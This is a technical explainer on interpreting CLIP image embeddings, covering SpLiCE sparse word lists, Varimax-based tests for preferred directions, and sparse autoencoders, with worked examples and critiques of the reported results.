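Call the centred image vector $z$, the vocabulary vectors $d_k$ and their weights $c_k$. SpLiCE solves

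$$\min_{c_k \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert \sum_k c_k d_k - z \Big\rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k c_k$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Ideally the penalty would be on the number of words, but there are too many short combinations of 15,000 words to try them all. Penalizing total weight is the usual substitute, known as the lasso, and makes the problem convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. In the solution, every word with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the part of $z$ still unexplained, and no other word has a larger one.

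Values of $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3 give lists of 5 to 20 words on most datasets. Bhalla and colleagues recommend 10 to 30 words, and cite research that found people best understand explanations with fewer than 32 concepts.

To turn a list back into an embedding, SpLiCE adds up the weighted vectors, rescales the sum to length one, adds the average image vector and rescales again. Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) point out in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* that a procedure of this kind discards the length of the centred vector, so even a perfect list won't restore the embedding exactly. The loss is minor, because Bhalla and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of about 0.3 between images, and at that value a perfect list would rebuild a typical embedding with a cosine similarity of about 0.997 to the original.

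### Why the weights cannot be negative

Without the condition $c_k \ge 0$, a description could contain "minus 0.04 tiger", and it isn't clear how to interpret that. A negative weight would make sense if CLIP put opposites in opposite directions, so that "night" was minus "day". Bhalla and colleagues tested this on 71 pairs of antonyms. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 before centring and 0.14 after, whereas exact opposites would have a similarity of −1.

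They also put "not" in front of each word in the vocabulary. The average similarity between a word and its negation was 0.87, or 0.61 after centring, which is higher than the similarity between a typical photograph and its own caption. The "not" therefore barely changes the output of CLIP's text encoder, so adding negated words to the vocabulary wouldn't help describe what a picture lacks.

Barring negative weights loses information. An embedding that points away from "snow" and one unrelated to snow both get a weight of zero for that word, although a classifier could easily treat the two images differently.

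### One image with two descriptions

The description depends heavily on which words are available. Suppose the space has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words: "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and "husky" at (0.6, 0.8). The image is also at (0.6, 0.8), and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

If "husky" gets a weight of $a$ and the other words get zero, the quantity to minimise is $(1-a)^2 + 0.4a$, which is smallest at $a = 0.8$. The unexplained part is then (0.12, 0.16). Its dot product is 0.12 with "dog" and 0.16 with "snow". Both are below 0.2, so neither word is added and the description is "husky 0.8".

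Deleting "husky" from the vocabulary changes the description to "dog 0.4, snow 0.6". The vectors for the two remaining words are perpendicular, so each weight is the image's coordinate minus $\lambda$. The rebuilt vector has a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the image. The photograph and the encoder are the same as before, and both lists reconstruct the embedding almost perfectly.

The second list wrongly includes snow if the photograph shows a husky on a living-room carpet, and the first list names the wrong breed if it shows a poodle in a snowdrift. Both photographs have the same embedding in this example, so we can't tell from the vector alone which list is right.

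The lasso picks "husky" when it is available because rebuilding the image exactly takes a total weight of 1 with "husky" but 1.4 with "dog" and "snow". It therefore tends to choose one specific word over several general ones. Bhalla and colleagues noticed that nouns dominate their descriptions on every dataset, and suggest that a word like "lemon" may replace "yellow" and "fruit". A search of the descriptions for "yellow" would then miss images of lemons.

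The penalty matters too. If $\lambda$ rises to 0.65 in the example without "husky", the dog disappears and only "snow 0.15" remains.

A missing word can be harmless. ImageNet has a class called curly-coated retrievers, which SpLiCE describes with "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Bhalla and colleagues consider this a perfect summary, since the breed is a black retriever with a poodle's coat. But a reader who didn't know the class name might reasonably expect some of the images to show poodles.

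### Accuracy with a few words

To find out how much a list preserves, Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings from the lists and ran zero-shot classification on them. These are the results for lists of 20 to 35 words:

| Dataset | Original embedding | Rebuilt from words |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 (ten everyday classes) | 96% | 96% |
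| VOC 2007 (objects) | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, accuracy no longer drops. It stays at 55.2 per cent on ImageNet and rises from 75.0 to 76.8 per cent on CIFAR100, a set of tiny photographs in 100 classes. But a list of 512 words is too long for anyone to take in as a description, and with as many vectors as the embedding has numbers, a close reconstruction is little evidence that the words are apt.

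Linear probes lost even less. On CIFAR100, a probe trained on the original embeddings scored 0.97 on them and 0.96 on embeddings rebuilt from three words. On MIT-States, the score was 0.883 with either four words or the full 512-number embedding, so that test is of little use for finding out what the four words leave out.

A later replication was much less favourable. In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) tested SpLiCE on a CLIP model that labels 61.9 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 42.9 per cent with the rebuilt embeddings. SpLiCE also scored 51.3 out of 100 for how well the rebuilt embeddings preserve the model's original predictions, right or wrong. The paper calls this faithfulness, but it measures agreement between two sets of predictions and doesn't show which concepts a prediction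 depends on. For roughly half of the photographs, the word list therefore describes a vector that CLIP would label differently from the original embedding.

Peirone and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own, and the result depends on how many words each list may contain. ImageNet is also a hard case because many of its classes are species and breeds, such as the red-breasted merganser, whose names aren't in the vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues found the same weakness, and adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy significantly.

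### What the words leave out

In the SpLiCE paper, describing embeddings with words gives good classification accuracy but, oddly, poor reconstruction. Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random vectors and with dictionaries fitted to image or text embeddings. The words did far better than the other dictionaries on zero-shot classification, but were often no better than the random vectors on cosine similarity with the original embedding.

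A moderate cosine similarity between an embedding and its reconstruction is weak evidence that the words are the right ones, because a large enough dictionary of random vectors can also rebuild a fair part of any embedding. By a rough calculation, the best match for a given vector among 15,000 random ones in 512 dimensions has a cosine similarity of about 0.17. Twenty of them, each picked to match what the earlier ones leave unexplained, together reach about 0.65. *What's in an Earth Embedding?*, a 2026 paper that applies SpLiCE to encoders of geographical locations, counts a cosine well above zero as reasonable reconstruction, but it would need a comparison with random vectors to support that reading.

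Bhalla and colleagues believe that the missing part is non-semantic. CLIP would then violate their second condition by encoding things like lighting and camera position, which a list of concepts isn't meant to capture. This is plausible for some of the missing part. Dhimoïla and colleagues, for instance, found directions that matter a lot for reconstructing embeddings but hardly matter for matching images with captions.

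The alternative is that the missing part also contains meaning that the list failed to express. Zero-shot accuracy can't be used to tell which is true, because it depends only on the dot products of the image with the class-name vectors, and SpLiCE builds its reconstructions from the same kind of vector. For example, an image's embedding might be (0.70, 0.71), where the first coordinate is "dog" and the second is something the vocabulary has no word for. Whether the second coordinate represents the camera angle or the breed, SpLiCE returns "dog", the cosine between the reconstruction and the original is 0.70, and a classifier that chooses between dogs and cats works as before.

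A few tasks need more information than the vocabulary offers, and these help show what was lost. Adding the class names improved results on ImageNet, which could only happen if the original lists had been losing information about species. Peirone and colleagues also tested caption retrieval on Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs. A correct caption ranked first for 67.2 per cent of the images with the original embeddings and for 36.4 per cent with the rebuilt ones. Captions describe what is in a picture and seldom mention where the camera stood, so much of the missing information must have been content. Radford and colleagues found that linear probes did better than zero-shot classification, which suggests the same.

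None of this shows how much of the loss comes from each source, and some must come from keeping the lists short, whatever the vocabulary. But not everything the words miss is "non-semantic". Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) also prove, in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, that any fixed vocabulary that cannot express the true concepts must leave some error.

### Changing the recipe

Bhalla and colleagues changed their design choices one at a time and measured the effect on accuracy, cosine similarity and what they call semantic relevance. To measure semantic relevance, they used CLIP to calculate the distance between the set of words in a description and the set of words in human captions of the same image.

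Leaving out the centring made all three scores worse. Allowing negative weights improved the cosine slightly but lowered semantic relevance, because the negative words often named things not in the picture. A smaller vocabulary written by a language model, which earlier methods had used, gave clearly lower accuracy and worse reconstruction.

They also built a second vocabulary from the captions of MS-COCO instead of LAION. With 10,000 words each, the two vocabularies scored almost the same on accuracy and cosine similarity. With 5,000 words each, cosine similarity stayed the same but accuracy fell. The choice of vocabulary hardly affects these scores as long as the vocabulary is big, but it could still matter for which words appear in the lists, since the lists with and without "husky" also had nearly equal scores.

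### What people thought of the lists

In a user study, Bhalla and colleagues showed people twenty random ImageNet photographs that the model had classified correctly. Each photograph came with two lists of the six most important concepts, one from SpLiCE and one from either LF-CBM or IP-OMP, two earlier methods that build a classifier on concept scores. Participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for relevance to the image, relevance to the model's prediction, and informativeness.

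SpLiCE did significantly better (at a threshold of p = 0.01) on relevance to the image and on informativeness. Bhalla and colleagues don't claim a significant advantage on relevance to the prediction, which is the question closest to transparency. Even a higher rating there would have been weak evidence, because participants could see whether "snow" suited the photograph but not whether the classifier had used it. Every prediction was also correct, so the study didn't test whether the lists help anyone understand a mistake.

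### Swimwear in CIFAR100

SpLiCE is more reliable when it describes a whole dataset. Bhalla and colleagues averaged the descriptions of all the images in a class and looked at the words with the largest weights. For the class "woman" in CIFAR100, "bra" and "swimwear" were in the top ten. For "man", the only clothing words in the top fifty were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the photographs by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 pictures in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

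The same approach associated monarch butterflies in ImageNet with "lilac flowers", and nearly half of the butterfly photographs in the validation set have purple flowers. In a collection of car photographs from 1991 to 2012, the weights on "convertible" and "yellow" generally rose and fell with the yearly shares of convertibles and yellow cars.

It also gave a misleading result for ImageNet's kimono class, where "doll" had the seventh-highest weight although every photograph shows a real person. Bhalla and colleagues suspect a bias in CLIP or in its training captions.

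An imperfect list is good enough for this kind of audit, because errors in individual descriptions partly cancel out in the average and an auditor who doubts a word can look at the pictures. Photographs of women in CIFAR100 often show swimwear, but this finding about the data doesn't mean that any particular classifier relies on swimwear to recognise women.

### Removing the glasses

The most direct way to test whether a description matters to a decision is to edit the description and see what changes. Bhalla and colleagues did this with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They set the weights on "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero, then measured how well classifiers could still recognise glasses and gender.

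| Classifier | Gender | Glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, original embedding | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Zero-shot, rebuilt from words | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Zero-shot, after removing glasses | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the word weights | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Probe, after removing glasses | 0.85 | 0.59 |

The paper calls the removal surgical. To judge how much information about glasses remains, we need to know what a classifier could score without looking at the picture. That depends on how many of the test faces wore glasses, which the paper doesn't report. If half did, guessing would score 0.50. The zero-shot classifier's lead over guessing would then have fallen from 0.38 to 0.19, half of what it was, and the probe's from 0.38 to 0.09, about a quarter.

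About 6.5 per cent of the faces in CelebA as a whole are labelled as wearing glasses. On a test set with that share, always answering "no glasses" would score 0.935 and beat every classifier in the table. A trained probe would normally learn to do at least that well, so its score of 0.88 suggests that the test set was more balanced, and the right baseline is probably closer to 0.50.

Accuracy can also fall without a loss of information. Both classifiers used the weight on "glasses", so removing it may only have left their thresholds in the wrong place. A stricter test is to train a new probe on the edited descriptions. The probe might use related words such as "sunglasses" or "optician" to recover much of the information that the edit appeared to remove.

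The same technique helped on Waterbirds, where Bhalla and colleagues removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest". Accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 0.48 to 0.60, while accuracy on land birds on land fell by only 0.01. However, a person had to choose which words to remove. The probe also probably still depends on the background, since it chooses between only two kinds of bird and gets 40 per cent of these water birds wrong.

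These edits affect only a system that uses the words or the rebuilt embedding. If the deployed classifier uses the original vector, deleting "glasses" from the vector's description doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

Peirone and colleagues tried a similar edit on descriptions of videos, but they wanted it to have little effect. They took two similar videos, deleted one concept from the description and recalculated how similar the two descriptions were. The similarity dropped sharply with SpLiCE and barely changed with their own method, GRACE. They count this in favour of GRACE, because a description should still work with one wrong word. The small change is a drawback for someone who wants to remove a concept and see the effect.

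### Whether the same words come back

SpLiCE solves a separate problem for each image, and nothing makes it describe similar images with similar words. Peirone and colleagues object to this in particular. They trained sparse classifiers to predict the kind of activity in a video, such as cooking or sport, from the concept weights alone. The classifiers used about 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and about 28 with GRACE's. SpLiCE's weights gave better predictions (a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5), so they did contain the relevant information, but it was spread over many words.

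Kamiya and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with text. They studied prompt learning, which replaces the words around a class name in "a photo of a …" with numbers tuned to improve accuracy. They used SpLiCE to describe each class's text embedding before and after this tuning. Across 11 datasets, an average of only 1.6 of the ten words with the largest weights stayed in the top ten. For satellite pictures of annual crop land, "farmland" and "crops" dropped out of the top hundred, and "defend" and "baseman" moved into the top ten.

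Prompt learning may really have changed the embedding that much, since it raised accuracy on those satellite images by 60 points. But Kamiya and colleagues warn that correlated words can replace one another in the lasso solution, so some of the change in the word list may come from the method. They also note that the LAION vocabulary contains misspellings and probably has too few terms for satellite images.

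Their figures show how little of a vector the top ten words may represent. Rebuilding the learned prompts with a cosine of 0.98 took about 450 words. Text embeddings and vocabulary come from the same encoder here, so the modality gap isn't to blame. (Learned prompts are an unusual kind of text, admittedly, because nothing forces them to resemble anything a person would write.)

Several newer methods change how the words are chosen. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) finds concepts starting from the encoder, uses a multimodal language model to name and filter them, and keeps a subset that reconstructs the embeddings well. GRACE keeps a fixed vocabulary but learns one rule for all images. It compares the image with every word, uses a small network to reduce the weight of irrelevant matches, and rotates the weighted sum of word vectors towards the region where image embeddings lie. It is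 trained to preserve the similarities between images rather than each exact vector. On ImageNet, its accuracy was 48.0 per cent and its agreement score was 60.2, both better than SpLiCE's but well below the original embedding's.

*Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* (2025) introduced EXPLAIN-R, which learns a substitute embedding made of concepts evident in the image. Peirone and colleagues take the evidence for those concepts from a separate captioning model. In their ImageNet test, EXPLAIN-R was right 50.8 per cent of the time, nearly eight points more often than SpLiCE, but it agreed with CLIP's own predictions slightly less often, at 50.2 per cent. When trained on Flickr30k itself, it ranked a correct caption first for 74.5 per cent of the images, a better result than CLIP's. Some of that gain may come from filtering out noise, but the captioning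 model also processes the image, and its words can include things that CLIP's embedding does not contain.

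## Testing for preferred directions without choosing the words first

SpLiCE's lists depend on which words are available, so they can't show whether the embeddings have any structure of their own. Zhao and colleagues first test whether a collection of embeddings has preferred directions, then look for those directions, and attach words to them only at the end.

### A cloud that looks the same after turning

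A distribution with density $f$ is rotationally invariant if $f(x) = f(xR)$ for every rotation $R$, meaning that it looks the same after any rotation about the origin. The standard Gaussian has this property because its density depends only on the length of $x$. Two round clouds of points side by side don't have it, because a quarter turn puts one above the other.

Zhao and colleagues remove stretching from the embeddings before testing them, because a cloud of points that is merely longer in one direction than another would also fail the test. They write the table of embeddings $A$, with one row per image, as a singular value decomposition, $A \approx UDV^\top$. The $k$ columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions that capture as much of the embeddings as possible. The diagonal matrix $D$ records how much each direction captures. $U$ holds each image's position along these directions, rescaled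 so that all directions count equally. Since the stretching is in $D$, they test only $U$, leaving out its first column, which mostly reflects the average embedding.

The test also needs a comparison sample with no preferred directions. Zhao and colleagues make one by applying a separate random rotation to each row of $U$, which changes the row's direction but not its length. They rotate the rows separately because a shared rotation would only turn the whole cloud. They repeat this many times and calculate the same statistic on each scrambled table. The p-value is the share of scrambled tables that score at least as high as the real one. A few unusually long rows produce extreme values in every direction, but the scrambled tables contain rows of the same lengths, so those rows alone should not produce a low p-value.

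### Kurtosis and Varimax

The first statistic uses kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For the entries $u_j$ of column $j$, with mean $\mu_j$,

$$\kappa_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_j-\mu_j)^4]}{\left(\mathbb{E}[(u_j-\mu_j)^2]\right)^2}, \qquad TS_1 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lvert \kappa_j - 3\rvert$$

A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3, while a feature that equals 1 in 5 per cent of images and 0 in the rest has one of about 18. But a singular vector may mix several features, and a mixture looks more Gaussian than the individual features, so $TS_1$ can miss structure that isn't aligned with the columns.

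The second statistic therefore searches over all rotations for the one that maximises a score called Varimax. Write $b_\ell$ for an image's coordinate on axis $\ell$ after the rotation (an entry of $UR$), and a bar for the average over all images. Then

$$TS_2 = \max_R v(U,R), \qquad v(U,R) = \sum_{\ell}\Big(\overline{b_\ell^4} - \big(\overline{b_\ell^2}\big)^2\Big)$$

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, point out that the subtracted term is the same for every rotation when the columns of $U$ are perpendicular and equally long. Varimax then maximises the sum of fourth powers. An image at (1, 0) adds 1 to that sum, but if the axes turn by 45 degrees, both its coordinates have size 0.71 and it adds only 0.5. Varimax therefore favours axes on which each image has one large coordinate and the rest are near zero. For points spread evenly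 around a circle, the average contribution per point is 0.75 wherever the axes point, so no rotation is better than another.

On the photographs in ImageNet's validation set, both statistics lay clearly outside the range of the scrambled tables. Zhao and colleagues show this as a plot and give no p-value. They do give p-values for two controls that contain only noise:

| Control | Kurtosis | Varimax |
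|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of embeddings | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| CLIP embeddings of white-noise images | 0.62 | 0.81 |

The white-noise images are the more useful control because they suggest that CLIP doesn't impose strong preferred directions regardless of the input. However, the p-values for these images rose as Zhao and colleagues kept more singular vectors. The p-values should show no trend if there are no preferred directions, so the leading singular vectors may contain a little structure even for white noise.

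### What a rejection establishes

Clustering breaks rotational symmetry, whatever causes it. ImageNet's validation set consists of 50 photographs from each of 1,000 classes, so an encoder that puts photographs of the same class together will produce clusters. An encoder that sent each class to a random spot would have no direction for "animal" or "red", and would put spaniels no closer to terriers than to fire engines on average, but with this many photographs the test would almost certainly reject symmetry.

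The test therefore supports the weakest of the five claims about structure, that the embeddings prefer some directions, in a slightly stricter form where stretching alone no longer counts. It doesn't show that the directions match human concepts, or even that they relate to what is in the pictures. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't deal with structured noise. A watermark on some of the photographs could produce a preferred direction just as a dog could.

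Rejecting symmetry also doesn't show how much structure there is, because with 50,000 images the test can detect even a slight departure from symmetry. An untrained encoder given real photographs would have been a stricter control than noise, as it was in the tests of additivity. Photographs differ in brightness and colour, and these differences alone may break the symmetry even without training.

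### Finding the directions and naming them

The psychologist Henry Kaiser proposed varimax in 1958 for factor analysis, which summarises many measurements with a few underlying factors. Given students' exam answers, for instance, varimax might turn two mathematically convenient directions into "linguistic" and "logical-mathematical" ability. Statisticians objected that every rotation of the factors fits the data equally well, so the data give no basis for choosing one. Rohe and Zeng answer with the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that, among distributions with independent components, only the Gaussian is rotationally invariant. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data do give a basis for choosing a rotation.

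Zhao and colleagues apply this to CLIP. They rescale the table of embeddings, compute its singular value decomposition, and choose the rotation $R$ that maximises $v(UD, R)$. This gives

$$A \approx UDV^\top = (UDR)(VR)^\top = ZY^\top$$

The columns of $Y$ are the concept directions, which are perpendicular to one another, and $Z$ contains each image's weight on each direction. The rotation cancels out in the product, so it doesn't reduce reconstruction accuracy. At similar numbers of concepts, the rebuilt embeddings were closer to the originals than SpLiCE's. The two kinds of description are hard to compare, though, because every image here gets weights on the same $k$ directions instead of its own few words, as in SpLiCE. Many of the weights are small but few are exactly zero, and some are negative.

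To name a direction, Zhao and colleagues look at the images with the largest weights on it, or rank a pool of text descriptions by their dot product with it. The descriptions come from earlier research, in which ChatGPT wrote them for ImageNet classes. The modality gap has little effect on the ranking, because a constant offset adds the same amount to every description's score.

One hand-picked direction had pictures of butterflies on flowers, and all its top descriptions were about butterflies feeding. Another, picked at random from 50, had pictures of screws, and its descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers. Someone looking at that list might guess "thin, straight objects", a reasonable concept that none of the descriptions names. The unrotated singular vectors were harder to read and mixed furniture with animals. Arithmetic with the directions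 also worked in one test, where "group of dogs" minus "single dog" plus "bird" retrieved groups of birds.

### When Varimax finds the true concepts

Zhao and colleagues adapt a theorem by Rohe and Zeng on when the rotation is correct. It assumes that the images are independent draws, that the amounts of the $k$ concepts in an image are statistically independent of one another, and that each amount has a kurtosis above 3. Under these assumptions, the rotation with the highest expected Varimax score recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and signs.

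The reason is that mixing makes tails lighter. Take independent amounts $z_j$ with mean zero, variance one and kurtosis $\kappa$, and mix them with weights $a_j$ whose squares add up to one. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j a_j z_j\Big)^4\Big] = 3 + (\kappa - 3)\sum_j a_j^4$$

A pure concept with a kurtosis of 18 scores 18, and an equal mixture of two such concepts scores 10.5, so Varimax selects the pure one. In *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"*, Han and Zhang (2022) use the formula behind these scores to work out how much data the method needs. The number of images must grow at least as fast as $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of concepts. Up to a constant factor, that is 2,500 images for 50 concepts and about 262,000 for 512.

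Concepts in photographs are often not independent. Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs show water alone, another 5 per cent show a boat on water, and the rest show neither. Let "water" be the vector (1, 0) and "boat" the vector (0, 1), so that a boat on water is at (1, 1). Varimax then puts its axes at about 45 degrees to both concept vectors. One axis stands for a boat and water together, and the other for water minus boat. A photograph of water alone has a weight of about 0.7 in absolute value on each axis. The top images for the first axis would all show boats, so anyone naming it would probably write "boat" and overlook the water.

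Varimax doesn't always need independence. If every image belongs to exactly one class, the classes can't be independent, because an image in the butterfly class can't also be in the screw class. Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax still works in a model of this kind, provided the data aren't centred first. However, the kurtosis condition excludes common concepts. Rohe and Zeng calculate that a concept that is either present or absent fails this condition if it occurs in between 21 and 79 per cent of images, as "outdoors" might. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) relies on the same two conditions, independence and heavy tails, and mentions a long-standing controversy over what the rotation means.

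The assumptions also seem to fail for CLIP. If concepts are uncorrelated, have perpendicular vectors and differ in strength, a singular value decomposition of the centred embeddings finds them without any rotation. Varimax then helps only where strengths are nearly equal. (Rohe and Zeng's own model is looser and does need the rotation.) But the unrotated directions were jumbled, and rotating them helped. Either many of the concepts are almost equally strong or, more likely, the assumptions are wrong for these embeddings. In that case, Varimax may still produce readable directions, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

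### Whether a fixed vocabulary must leave an error

Another theorem in the paper concerns methods such as SpLiCE that fix the vocabulary in advance. Let the columns of $C^*$ be the true concept vectors, let $Z^*$ contain their weights, so that $A = Z^*C^{*\top}$, and let the columns of $C_W$ be the word vectors. Suppose that even the best combinations of words miss the true concepts by at least $\delta$:

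$$\min_P \lVert C_W P - C^* \rVert_F \ge \delta$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Zhao and colleagues prove that the reconstruction error is then at least

$$\min_Z \lVert A - Z C_W^\top \rVert_F \ge \sigma_k(Z^*)\,\delta$$

where $\sigma_k(Z^*)$ is the smallest of the $k$ singular values of $Z^*$.

The proof is sound, but $P$ and $Z$ may contain any numbers. If the word vectors span the whole space, some $P$ builds every concept exactly, so $\delta$ has to be zero and the theorem's lower bound on the error is zero. Fifteen thousand word vectors very probably span 512 dimensions, although neither paper reports checking this. If they do, SpLiCE's error must come from its restrictions on the weights, which can't be negative and of which only a few can be nonzero.

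The ban on negative weights would not by itself limit which vectors can be rebuilt. Bhalla and colleagues centre the word vectors on the vocabulary's own average, so some combination with only positive weights adds up to exactly zero. Adding enough of that combination to any description makes every weight positive without changing the rebuilt vector, though it makes the list of words longer. For example, with three word vectors of equal length at 120 degrees to one another, "minus the first" is the same as "the second plus the third".

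That leaves sparsity as the main cause of SpLiCE's poor reconstruction. This fits the SpLiCE experiments, where allowing negative weights hardly improved the reconstruction, while lists of 512 words lost no zero-shot accuracy. The poor reconstruction is a reason to look for vectors that can reconstruct embeddings more accurately from a short list, as sparse autoencoders try to do, but it isn't evidence that words cannot express what CLIP encodes.

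### Removing the background

Zhao and colleagues also used their directions to edit embeddings. They decomposed each dataset into 50 concepts, set the weights of the irrelevant ones to zero, rebuilt the embeddings and ran zero-shot classification.

| Dataset and measure | Original | All 50 concepts | Irrelevant ones removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, average | 84.8% | 85.5% | 89.6% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 38.1% | 39.0% | 60.7% |
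| iWildCam, accuracy | 6.23% | 3.83% | 18.8% |
| CelebA, average | 81.2% | 78.1% | 82.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 74.2% | 74.9% | 75.1% |

Waterbirds is the clearest success and the paper's best evidence that some of the directions affect decisions in the way their names suggest. Rebuilding from all 50 concepts changed almost nothing, so the gain of nearly 22 points in the worst group came from removing concepts. A gap of 29 points between the average and the worst group remained. Trager and colleagues had achieved a similar gain by averaging captions over backgrounds. The two edits are closely related because the directions are perpendicular, so removing one from the image has nearly the same effect on the dot product as removing it from the class captions.

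iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes, and the irrelevant feature is the location. Accuracy tripled, but recall averaged over the classes rose only from 0.002 to 0.006. A classifier that gave the same answer for every photograph would score 1/182, or 0.0055. Much of the gain may therefore come from choosing a common class more often, without getting any better at telling animals apart.

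On CelebA's hair-colour task, this time with eyeglasses as the irrelevant feature, the gap between the average and the worst group grew slightly, from 7.0 to 7.5 points. Glasses may have had little influence on the hair classifier to begin with.

Zhao and colleagues did use words to choose which concepts to remove. For Waterbirds, they wrote descriptions that paired types of bird with types of background, and removed a concept if its top descriptions shared a background but named different birds. For iWildCam, they wrote separate descriptions of animals and locations, and looked for concepts whose vectors were close to the location set. They did the same for CelebA with hair and glasses. The selection is automatic once the descriptions exist, but someone has to suspect that the background is a problem before writing them.

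## Learning the concept dictionary from the embeddings

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns its dictionary from the embeddings instead of taking it from a word list. It learns to rebuild each embedding from a few directions, which people name afterwards. Varimax also learns its directions, but it can return at most as many as the embedding has numbers, and an SAE usually learns several times that many. SAEs can rebuild embeddings closely, but most of their directions change when someone repeats the training, and most respond only to images or only to text.

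### From the embedding to a code and back

Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, write out the standard design. Each unit $j$ of the SAE has an encoder vector $w_j$, an offset $\beta_j$ and a dictionary vector $d_j$ of length one. All units share a centre, $b$. The encoder subtracts the centre from the embedding $x$, compares the result with every encoder vector, and replaces negative values with zero:

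$$a_j = \max\big(0,\; w_j\cdot(x-b)+\beta_j\big)$$

The TopK step then keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. The remaining values, $c_j$, are the sparse code, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the embedding:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j c_j d_j$$

Training adjusts all the vectors and offsets to make the average of $\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2$ small. This loss doesn't refer to concepts. The hope is that concept directions let the SAE rebuild embeddings from a few parts with the least error, so that training finds them anyway.

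Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and penalised the total activation instead, as SpLiCE does. This penalty shrinks the weights, whereas TopK does not. The shrinkage is why the husky in the earlier example got a weight of 0.8 instead of 1.

An SAE is faster than SpLiCE because it computes the code in one pass instead of solving a new optimisation problem for each image, but it can count the same content twice. For example, suppose the dictionary has the same three vectors, "dog" at (1, 0), "snow" at (0, 1) and "husky" at (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder uses these vectors too, with no offsets. An image at (0.6, 0.8) then gives activations of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. Keeping only the largest gives "husky 1.0", which reconstructs the image exactly. Keeping the two largest gives "husky 1.0, snow 0.8", which reconstructs it as (0.6, 1.6), because "husky" already includes the snow. Training adjusts the encoder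 to reduce such errors on average, but the encoder doesn't correct the code for each individual image.

TopK also gives every image the same number of concepts, although a picture of a blank wall can presumably be described with fewer than a picture of a street market. BatchTopK lets the number vary by keeping the largest activations across a whole batch. With an average of two per image and a batch of three images, it keeps the six largest, which might be four for the market and one for each of the others.

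Jacquier and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 units on embeddings from a CLIP model. On ImageNet, 32 active units per image explained 78 per cent of the variation in the embeddings, and 128 explained 87 per cent. By the same rough calculation as for the word lists, 32 well-chosen vectors out of 8,192 random ones would explain about half the variation, so training improves the dictionary considerably.

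*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) trains an SAE, called a Matryoshka SAE, with many values of $k$ at once. The loss adds up the errors from rebuilding the embedding with only the strongest unit, the two strongest, the four strongest, and so on. The broadest concepts should then have the largest activations, and finer details smaller ones. After training, the SAE can drop the limit on the number of units and use every unit with a positive activation.

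One version of this SAE rebuilt ImageNet embeddings with an average cosine similarity of 0.997, and a linear probe's predictions from the original and rebuilt embeddings matched 98.7 per cent of the time. But 17 per cent of the units were active for a typical image. The SAE has eight units for every number in the embedding, so a typical code has about 1.4 times as many non-zero weights as the embedding has numbers. Although that is sparse relative to the dictionary, it is too many to read as a description. A TopK SAE trained with a limit of 64 active units per image reached 93.0 per cent agreement.

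### Giving a direction a name

SAE units, like Varimax directions, get their names from their top images or from text. The top images can be misleading, because a unit may respond to koalas at full strength and to any grey fur at half strength. Jacquier and colleagues therefore also looked at images from the middle and bottom of the activation range. In the examples they show from a vision model trained on class labels, the images became less coherent as the activation fell.

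Zaigrajew and colleagues name concepts by comparing each dictionary vector with the embeddings of the words in a vocabulary. They report over 120 concepts verified in both images and text. Their smallest dictionary has 4,096 units, so these concepts are at most a few per cent of the units an SAE learns.

Naming a direction after the nearest word always produces a label, even when no word is close. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) shows a direction that this procedure labelled "lure". Its top images are of freshly caught fish and anglers with their equipment, so "fishing" would be a better label. A poor vocabulary only produces poor labels here, and anyone can check them against the images, whereas in SpLiCE the vocabulary also determines which vectors the description can use.

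### Which directions come back

An SAE starts training from random weights, and its loss may have many solutions that are about equally good. If a second run finds different concepts, the first run's description of an image was one of many possible descriptions.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, a study of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2, and AIMv2, which learns by predicting the next piece of its input. They collected 600,000 embeddings by passing MS-COCO through the models, and compared five ways of learning a dictionary. SAEs gave the best reconstruction for a given number of active concepts, with BatchTopK slightly ahead of the others.

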